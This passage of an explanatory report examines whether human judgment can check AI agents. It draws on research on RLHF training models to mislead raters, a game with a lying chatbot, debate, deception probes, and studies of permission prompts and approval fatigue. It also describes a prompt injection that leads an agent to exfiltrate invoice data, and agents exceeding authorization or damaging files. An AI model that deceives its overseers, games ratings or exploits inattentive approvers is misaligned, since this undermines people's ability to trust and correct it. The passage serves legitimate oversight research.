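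The experiment does not show whether the warnings helped people tell good health advice from bad, because it did not ask them to. Participants rated their trust in AI generally and their comfort with using it for various tasks. Some results suggest that the warnings had a selective effect. They reduced people's preference for AI over web search on medical questions but not for emotional companionship, and trust fell most among people who knew least about AI, who had trusted it most. So warnings may help people decide which tasks to give an AI and may correct the most trusting users, but neither effect would help someone identify one bad medical answer among ten.

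A warning that appears with every answer contains no information about which answers are wrong. It may lower trust in all of them equally. In an invented example of this effect, an approver receives 100 payment requests, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad.

| | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | Bad share of approved requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18% |
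| After the warning | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18% |

The warning stops four bad payments and sixteen good ones, and an approved payment is about as likely to be bad as before. The warning could still be worthwhile if each bad payment loses $4,000 and each refused good one requires only a phone call. General suspicion would be an even better policy if most requests were bad, as most moves were in the puzzle experiment. But the approver would be no better at judging agents unless the warning made them look at something new, such as the courier's record.

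### How ratings can reward persuasion

An agent's polish may come from its training. Developers train many language models on people's opinions of their answers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and this can reward a model for convincing people. First, people rate or compare answers the model has written. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model over many rounds so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

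Nothing in this process measures truth directly. If raters can't tell whether an answer is right, they have to go by how it reads, and the reward model learns to score answers the same way. Suppose a rater compares two draft replies from a selling agent. In the first, the agent says that the stock list is from last night and the tablets may have sold since. In the second, it says that all twenty are ready to ship. A rater who can't see the stockroom may well prefer the second, and after thousands of similar choices the agent will write that way, even though no one wanted it to mislead buyers.

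A formula shows why this can happen:

approval = (share of answers that are right × approval of right answers) + (share that are wrong × approval of wrong answers)

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 65%. If the model becomes right 60% of the time, approval rises to 70%. If it instead stays at 50% accuracy but makes its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 60% of them, approval rises to 75%. After that, a ten-point gain in accuracy adds only three points of approval instead of five. On questions it can't answer correctly, the model can raise its approval rate only by being more persuasive.

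Real raters seem to have the weaknesses on which this argument depends. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people who evaluated answers from several AI models often confused correctness with qualities such as relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface features as the tasks got denser. Raters also tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, according to an analysis of Anthropic's preference data cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a reward model can learn from such data to reward agreement, so that further training makes the language model agree with false claims more often. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

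In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure the effect on people. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, allowing three minutes for each, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, allowing ten. Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

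| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests that imitate how people check | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges put in about as much effort after the models' training as before. The trained story model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests the judges thought of.

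Later work has seriously weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model, training with general chatbot ratings raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges or retrain the programming model, where the cuts were less severe.

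Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. They say that many companies also have to shorten texts, and that people with little time can't check long documents either. The critics are right that the figures shouldn't be used to estimate how much ordinary training misleads people. But the two results are consistent. Training improved the arguments when neither the model nor the reward model could find the right answer, and it improved the answers when both could. Wen and colleagues had also found that a model they trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

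For an agent that sells tablets, it therefore matters whether anyone who rated its messages could check the stockroom. A developer could score the agent on whether the tablets arrived in the promised condition. If the developer instead scores it on how satisfied buyers are at the end of the chat, the agent is in much the same position as the model that got the shortened stories.

### Do better models write better?

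Fluency may still be informative, because stronger models both write better and make fewer mistakes. The corrected experiment partly supports this, because the same training raised both accuracy and the reward model's score. A buyer who receives one garbled message and one clear one may be right to prefer the clear one.

But this argument is about differences between models, and a buyer usually has to judge a single message. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 60%, and half of all messages come from each. A buyer who recognizes the strong model by its prose should raise their estimate that the message is right from 75% to 90%. But if the strong model writes equally well when it is wrong, its prose can't help the buyer identify the 10% of its messages that are wrong.

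Writing quality also becomes a weaker clue as models improve, because once even cheap models write well, good prose no longer distinguishes a strong model from a weak one. In a survey by Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, about two-thirds of the 187 respondents who used language models had noticed one inventing facts. Of the respondents who had noticed, 58% said they recognized the problem by the poor quality of the content. The survey results don't include inventions that nobody noticed, and those were probably better written.

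Similar rates of bad deals for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 under ordinary instructions suggest that a stronger model isn't necessarily a more trustworthy seller either. A dishonest seller can use the best model available, and even an honest firm's model depends on an accurate stock list.

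## Can people tell which AI agent is deceiving them?

An arbiter who questions two agents can at least compare their answers, and one that seems reasonable on its own may look evasive beside the other. *RogueAI*, a detective game that its makers tried out on the public in 2026, puts people in roughly this position.

### Two suspects at a science festival

Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (*RogueAI*, 2026) ran the game for three days at an Italian science festival. Each visitor read a short case file, such as one about an insulting email sent from the festival's account, and then questioned two chatbot suspects. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers told one always to tell the truth and allowed the other to lie. They told both that the detective would shut off whichever one seemed guilty. Visitors could ask each chatbot up to four questions, and neither chatbot saw the other's answers.

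Visitors picked the liar in 235 of 415 completed sessions, or 56.6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 61%, so they probably did a little better than guessing. The game allows replays and records no personal details, so a few people may have played several sessions each, which would make the true interval somewhat wider.

Experiments with human liars imply almost the same accuracy, about 57%, for picking the lie from a pair of statements. The festival visitors did no better, even though they could ask questions and most judges in those experiments could not.

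Their accuracy was 60% in the email case, 55% in a case about stolen bank passwords and 47% in one where the liar impersonated a superhero. With so few sessions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### What the players tried

Asking more questions didn't help. Half of the players asked six or more, and those who asked all eight were right 56.4% of the time.

In 37% of sessions, the player directly accused a chatbot, such as by saying it was lying. Players were right in 50.6% of these sessions, compared with 60.2% of the others. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the accusers had already made up their minds, and that an accusation gives the chatbot a chance to deny it convincingly. Players may also accuse a suspect when they have run out of ideas. The gap has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it may be due to chance.

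Players who asked about a specific fact, such as a timestamp or an access log, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't. This gap could easily be due to chance. It also isn't evidence against checking facts, because players could ask about the access log but couldn't open it. Both chatbots could draw on the case file equally well, so their answers were just more statements to believe or doubt. Most players also asked both chatbots nearly identical questions, which made no clear difference.

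### A formula that did better

The lying chatbot's style partly revealed that it was lying. It asked the detective a question three times as often as the honest chatbot (0.36 times per answer, compared with 0.12), hedged in more of its answers (30%, compared with 17%), and wrote slightly less (71 words per answer, compared with 75).

Candussio and colleagues fitted a simple statistical formula to four markers of style: length, hedges, question marks and ellipses. On sessions held back from the fitting, the formula picked the liar 75.6% of the time. That is 19 percentage points better than the players did, a lead much too large to dismiss. Choosing the chatbot that wrote less was right 60.8% of the time, but this is only about 17 more correct sessions than the players managed, which is weak evidence that counting words beats human judgment.

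Still, the comparison is unfair to the players. The formula was fitted to about 330 sessions labeled with the right answer, while a player usually saw one session and found out who had lied only after choosing. It would be fairer to compare the formula with someone who had already played a few hundred games.

The markers may also come from the researchers' instructions. In all three cases, they told the lying chatbot to divert the conversation if the detective asked a particular incriminating question. Asking a question back is an easy way to do that, so the formula may partly detect the effects of one sentence in the prompt, and a swindler would write a different prompt. GPT-4.1 was also more than a year old when the paper appeared, and Candussio and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other models. A newer model might well lie in longer and more confident answers.

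In a market, a buyer who had learned from the festival sessions to distrust hedging could turn away an honest selling agent that admits its stock list may be out of date.

It is unclear whether the gap shows a limit of human judgment or only a lack of practice. The transcripts contained more information than the players used, and nobody had told them to pay attention to style, which suggests that practice would help. But training people to detect human lies has improved their accuracy by only a few points. Researchers could settle the question by giving people many games, telling them the answer after each one, and then testing them on a different model with a different prompt. If the improvement disappeared, people would have learned the habits of GPT-4.1 rather than how to spot deception. Even an arbiter who matched the formula's accuracy would blame the wrong agent in one case out of four.

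### Mafia games and deepfakes

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared how well an AI model, rather than a person, could detect AI and human liars in the party game Mafia. In the game, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and try to hide it from the rest. The researchers had GPT-4o agents play 35 games and took transcripts of 28 human games from an earlier project. GPT-4-Turbo then read the transcripts and guessed which two players were the mafia. It named at least one of them correctly in 52.3% of the AI transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. Random guessing would have done so in 37.8% and 40.3%.

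The evidence is too thin to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that AI models are better than people at this kind of deception. They analyzed 111 AI transcripts and 87 human ones, but these are the same 63 games cut off after different numbers of days. Even if every transcript had been a separate game, a six-point gap could easily be luck. Going by the published averages, the AI players also talked far more, at almost 30,000 words a game compared with about 430 for humans, so GPT-4-Turbo had two very different reading tasks. In any case, we can't infer much from its failures about how well a person would do.

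Studies of deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, recordings or texts that pass for real ones, did test human judgment. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, puts people's average accuracy at 55.5%. The confidence interval runs from 48.9% to 62.1%, so they may have done no better than guessing. Accuracy was 52% for text, 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio, although the audio figure rests on only eight results that varied widely. Measures such as training with feedback and help from AI were associated with a higher average of 65%. The search for papers ended in October 2024, so these results don't cover newer generators.

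Spotting a deepfake is a different task from spotting a liar, because an honest refurbishing firm may give its agent a synthetic face and a swindler can appear on camera in person. The more direct threat from deepfakes is that someone can impersonate the person vouching. Suppose the dental practice accepts a vouch because it arrives as a video message from another dentist the manager knows. If the video is fake, the real dentist's judgment is irrelevant. A digital signature made with that dentist's key would protect the practice better than a careful look at the video.

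### Letting the agents argue

The two chatbots at the festival couldn't respond to each other, but models can in "debate", a method that AI safety researchers have proposed for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The researchers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

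*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result. People answered questions about science-fiction stories that they weren't allowed to read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which had the story, argued for different answers over three rounds. For comparison, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time. People were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with the single model and 88% with the debate. In earlier research, people who could read the story scored 89% on similar questions.

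These judges were better prepared than festival visitors. The researchers trained 30 people, kept the 21 who did best on measures such as the quality of their explanations, and gave them weeks of practice. But the judges still had no direct access to the truth.

Later experiments used harder conditions and found smaller gains. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, and had GPT-4o argue about factual claims on the subject. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known topics in science and technology. By design, about half of its participants started with a false belief about the topic, which explains the low starting accuracy in the table.

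| Experiment | With a lone speaker | With two opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 78% (60% with no help) | 88% (60% with no help) |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

In both of the newer experiments, people learned something from a debate and nothing on average from a lone speaker. The last figure in the table is less impressive than the 16-point rise suggests, because it represents 53 correct answers from 92 people, with a confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%. The debate corrected some false beliefs, but afterwards these people were only about as accurate as the players at the festival.

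Earlier research was also mixed. Carro and colleagues write that short debates had not helped people answer difficult reading questions, and that debate had not consistently helped AI judges when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

Voting may help an arbitration panel more than discussion does. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgments after a debate, giving more weight to the confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, groups discussed the debate before answering again, and their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

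Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy here than in ordinary lie detection, where the two are almost unrelated. In one version of the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges were at least 75% confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. An arbiter might therefore rule on the cases where they are confident and ask for an investigation of the rest.

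### Why an opponent and a quotation help

A lone speaker controls what the judge hears. If a model has to defend a wrong answer about a story, it can describe the passages that fit and leave out the one that doesn't, and the judge can't know what is missing. Rahman and colleagues found that a lone adviser can often mislead people. When the adviser was wrong and the participant had started out right, only 49% of participants were still right at the end. When the adviser was right and the participant had started out wrong, 75% changed to the correct answer, so people followed good advice more often than bad advice.

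In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and wins by pointing out what the first speaker omitted. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a lone adviser and 8.6% of sessions with a debate.

This works much better if the judge can be sure that the missing passage exists. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the models could mark part of an argument as a quotation, and software showed the judge whether those words appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a debater could make up another version of the story. In a version with AI judges, accuracy fell when the researchers removed this tool. Accuracy was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, because free argument helped the side with the wrong answer.

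In the case of the twice-sold tablets, the selling agent might tell the arbiter that all twenty were in stock when the dental practice paid. The practice's agent could then quote an entry from the firm's sales log showing that the same twenty went to a school that morning. If software confirms that the entry is in the log, the arbiter no longer has to decide which agent sounds more honest. The practice's agent would need access to the log, and the log would have to be genuine.

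Hearing from a second agent may not be enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a preliminary test on programming problems in which two models each defended their own answer without seeing the other's. Neither AI judge did better than with one speaker, and the smaller judge did significantly worse. The festival chatbots also made their cases without seeing each other's, and so would two agents that each send an arbiter their own account of a sale. Letting each agent read the other's account and reply with evidence would probably work better.

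Whether a speaker has an opponent seems to matter more than whether the judge can ask questions. People in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read the transcript. AI judges were less accurate when a lone speaker was more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the true answer more.

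All of these results depend on somebody arguing for the truth. The researchers always assigned one debater to the right answer, which nobody does in a real dispute. If the practice's agent and the selling agent both rely on last night's stock list, neither will mention this morning's sale. Two agents could also agree on a false story if both would profit from it. Khan and colleagues point out that training had inclined their models to be honest, so debate might work less well with deceptive models.

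### Software as a lie detector

The simplest way to replace a human judge with a machine is to ask a language model whether a statement is a lie. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested this on 700 true and false statements by people, such as hotel reviews and court testimony. Four models made 39,200 judgments and were right about 54.6% of the time, close to the 54% for people. Giving the models research papers on a theory of deception barely changed their accuracy (54.5%) but greatly changed how often they called statements true. They did so 88% of the time with papers on truth-default theory and 32% of the time with papers on an approach that looks for checkable details.

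Other detectors examine the internal computations of the AI model that may be lying. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested two probes and two other detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. One of the probes reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?". One of the other detectors checks for a pattern in how strongly the model favors yes or no on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

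The researchers first tested the detectors on models that were prompted to lie. They then trained models to hide something without being prompted. One of these models believed the user was a woman, so it used feminine word endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, and then denied knowing the user's gender.

The table gives two measures for each detector. Balanced accuracy averages its success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 50%. The other is how often the detector would pick the lie from a random pair of one lie and one honest answer, which is closer to the festival players' task.

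| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Picks the lie from a pair, prompted | Picks the lie from a pair, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

On trained lies, the first probe's balanced accuracy is close to guessing, but it would still pick the lie from a pair 75% of the time. It tends to score lies higher, but Cooney and colleagues had set its cutoff using ordinary text, and that cutoff was wrong for these models. All three detectors therefore kept some ability to detect lies, and on the pair measure all three beat the festival players' 56.6%. However, the players and the detectors judged very different lies, and nobody has yet tested people and probes on the same ones.

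The fourth detector was another AI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the suspect model's written reasoning as well as its answers. It scored 82% on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed what the model believed. A model that leaves its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

A probe can also learn to detect something other than lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for this problem. In one test, they asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets, which broke the instruction, and a wrong answer appeared in square ones. Most of the probes rated the correct answer as less truthful, apparently because they had learned to detect disobedience. The "did you lie?"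 probe did badly on this test with one model but almost perfectly with another. The researchers then trained a new probe on examples that separate truth from obedience. It did well on all of their tests, but they expect it to have other weaknesses they haven't found.

Published success rates for such detectors also call for some caution. One earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff, the share it caught fell to 73%.

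It is hard to say which examples should count as lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that a model told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions, and that a prompt can sometimes change what a model seems to believe. The festival's lying chatbot was also playing a character, so the visitors' results may not apply to an agent that deceives a buyer for its own reasons.

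A buyer usually couldn't use the better detectors, because a probe requires the model's activations and the reasoning judge requires its private reasoning. The dental practice sees only the selling agent's messages. The company that runs the model could do the test and publish a signed result, but the practice would still have to decide whether to trust that company.

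## What people's approvals of agent actions show

The dental practice's manager can stop the purchasing agent from paying, even though the practice can't look inside the selling agent for signs of lying. Approving actions is one of the four jobs that proposals give to people, and many agents already ask for approval. When an agent proposes an action, such as sending $4,000 to a seller, the software holds it back and shows the person a short description, with buttons to allow or refuse it.

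The manager's approval may matter long after the payment is made. An auditor who finds that the manager approved sixty payments and refused none may conclude that the manager trusts the purchasing agent. Another agent might draw the same conclusion when deciding whether to act on the purchasing agent's requests. Some permission systems also use people's past approvals to predict what they would allow in future.

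Software can misjudge what a user's approval covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that stands in for the user of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier.

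### An experiment with 113 people

We learn less from a person's approval of an action if people also often approve things they didn't ask for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day, in which it handled email, arranged a trip to the airport and wrote up the travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the participant's request, such as booking a $35 ride, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages.

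One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. They allowed 94.1% of the requested actions and 96 of the 238 unrequested ones (40.3%). This 54-point gap is far larger than the 8-point gap in lie-detection experiments, so the approvals did help distinguish requested actions from unrequested ones. But in an average session, participants approved about 10 requested actions and 3 unrequested ones, so roughly one approved action in five was unrequested.

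People probably did much better here than at detecting lies because they only had to compare what they had asked for with an accurate description of the action. That comparison wouldn't help the dental practice's manager, because a request to pay for tablets that don't exist can match the order exactly.

Allowing an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which many would consider helpful. Excluding that action lowers the approval rate for unrequested actions to 32%. But some approvals contradicted what people had said earlier. Before the simulated day began, participants in another group said which kinds of action the assistant should never take. Fifty-six of the later prompts concerned a kind of action that the participant had ruled out, and participants allowed the action in 24 of those cases.

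### Why rules written in advance blocked less

Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts people saw. In one, an AI model reviewed the actions beforehand for a group of 44 participants. It let eight requested actions run automatically and flagged the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, for each participant to allow or block. Participants allowed 46% of the unrequested actions. If the software had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also three that participants wanted.

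The remaining 35 people wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Under these rules, 148 of 245 unrequested actions (60%) went ahead, about 20 percentage points more than in the group that was asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32).

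The rules blocked few unrequested actions because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". The software therefore asked them about 199 of the 245 unrequested actions, and they allowed 133 of those. "Never" rules blocked 31 actions, and "allow" rules let 15 through. The table shows how often people in each group approved an unrequested action when the software asked them.

| Unrequested action | Approving every action | After automated review | After writing rules |
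|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

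It is unclear why the people who wrote rules approved so much more. Part of the difference in the table arises because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so weren't shown the prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because more actions went ahead in the rule-writing group even with the automatic blocks counted. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan also recruited some of this group later, so the assignment was not fully random, though the result was similar among the people who joined at the start.

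The broad categories made it hard to commit to a rule. Someone who chose "never" for deletions would also have stopped the assistant from clearing out junk mail. Choosing "never" for private information wouldn't have interfered with the task, because neither of that category's two actions was part of it. Participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

People in all three groups reported feeling in control. Before counting a user's four rules for an agent as limits, an auditor should therefore check how many of them require the agent to ask the user.

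### Approvals in everyday use

Participants in this experiment made at most 18 decisions about an imaginary trip, while people who use coding agents may face hundreds of prompts in a working session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. The company had earlier put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. To find out whether people are paying attention, someone has to slip in a command that they should refuse.

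Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas the company's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. If ordinary users are anything like these testers, they approve dangerous commands nearly as often as harmless ones, so an approval is very weak evidence that a command is safe.

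Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with automated review, so it had a reason to want human reviewers to look bad. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and people may check commands more carefully when they do. But the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too big for this to explain easily.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that people haven't stopped judging altogether. A plan describes in ordinary language what the user will get, while a permission prompt often shows a line of code. Many of these rejections are probably requests for a different design, unrelated to safety, but they do show that people are reading the plans.

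Public complaints show what can happen when people don't or can't review an action. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 reports of coding agents misusing people's files, for example by wiping a drive or leaking passwords. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, approval was automatic, often because users had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files (a few reports belong to both groups). One prompt was for permission to run a setup script, which sounds routine but allows whatever code the script contains.

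People write such reports when something has gone wrong or they have found a weakness, so we can't infer from the 105 how often approvals fail in general. The reports do show that an agent may have had permission for an action that no person looked at. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

### Three meanings of a click on "allow"

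Suppose three managers each approve the $4,000 payment for the tablets. The first looks up the seller, compares the price with others and decides the order is sound. The second has approved forty purchases this month and clicks out of habit before reading. The third notices that the seller is new but approves anyway because patients are waiting. All three approvals leave the same record, though only the first reflects a considered judgment.

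Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the true figures for skimming and default approval are probably higher.

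The interviews suggest why. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. A third approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants.

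Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering too many prompts. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may have another cause, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because more than four out of five testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

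Checking less can be a sensible use of time. Some of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said they save their attention for important work and check less once a system has done well. The mistake is to count every approval as a judgment. If the second manager examined the first three purchases and approved the other thirty-seven without checking them, the forty approvals an auditor sees are evidence of only three judgments.

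Even a careful approval can be wrong if the person checks the wrong thing. Dissanayake and colleagues also had 36 people work on programming tasks with a coding agent. People readily found the agent's mistake when it caused a visible failure, but when nothing visibly failed, they often missed it while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the mistake, and others saw evidence of it but misread that evidence. Similarly, the manager who looks up the seller and compares prices has made a real effort but still doesn't know whether the tablets are in the stockroom.

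It would help an auditor to know whether a person considered a request before approving it. Time spent on the page is weak evidence, because a person can look at a request while thinking about something else. Occasionally planting requests that should be refused, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, would provide better evidence, since it would show whether the approver ever refuses them.

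### Would fewer and clearer prompts help?

Defenders of human approval can reply that bad prompts cause these problems. If software asked for approval less often and explained the consequences of each action, people would have the time and information to judge it properly.

There is good evidence for the part about information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

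The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different display. Everyone judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What people saw | Harmless requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 91.7% | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 90.0% | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
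| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 87.5% | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around a statement of the consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

From the first display to the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 points and approvals of harmless ones by only 6, so people were judging better rather than simply becoming more suspicious of everything. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The final step, from the log to the statement of consequences, reduced approvals of unsafe requests by about 8 points after adjustment, but this reduction may be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 20 points to an increase of 4).

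Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all the requests were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work, where such requests may be rare. The display also depends on software that correctly records what the agent did. In a separate test, that software detected 89% of violations, and approvers would not have been warned about the ones it missed. Hossain and colleagues point out that a confident but incorrect summary could itself mislead people.

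Other attempts at clearer displays have had worse results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people missed errors when they read lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

The evidence for asking less often is weaker. In Yan's experiment, automated review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and written rules cut it to about 11, but neither group refused more of the unrequested actions it saw. The groups differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that fewer prompts are useless. In Anthropic's test, people caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as they did after 50 prompts, but still missed most of them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used a model of users' time to decide when an agent should stop for confirmation.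 Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and participants finished about 14% faster with it. These results show that well-timed prompts are more convenient, but not that people make better judgments when they answer them.

Still, clear prompts are practical only if there are few of them, since people took about twice as long with the clearest display as with the short description. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that overseers need. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) notes that attackers can also exploit tired reviewers.

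A more promising change is to let people review what an agent has done before it becomes final. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary copy until the user accepts them. The user can see which files the agent added, changed or deleted, and doesn't have to guess what a command will do. The agent can also inspect and undo its own changes. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. These results don't show how often a busy user would spot the damage at that point.

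This approach works only for actions that someone can reverse. Nobody can undo an agent's reading of a password, so the file system still requires approval before it allows access to sensitive files. A payment to a stranger is also hard to reverse. Unless a third party holds the $4,000 until the tablets arrive, the dental practice's manager has to approve the payment before there is any result to inspect.

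## When a person's trust carries information

People's trust may carry more information when they get feedback on earlier judgments, can compare claims with facts, know the person well, or have something to lose. A manager who must approve a payment before seeing the tablets can still learn from how earlier payments turned out. The person vouching for the seller in the dental practice's case has that advantage too, having bought from the seller before and found out each time whether the goods arrived. Most judges in lie-detection experiments, by contrast, assess a stranger they will never deal with, have no facts to check the stranger's claims against, and lose nothing if they are wrong.

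### Learning who was right

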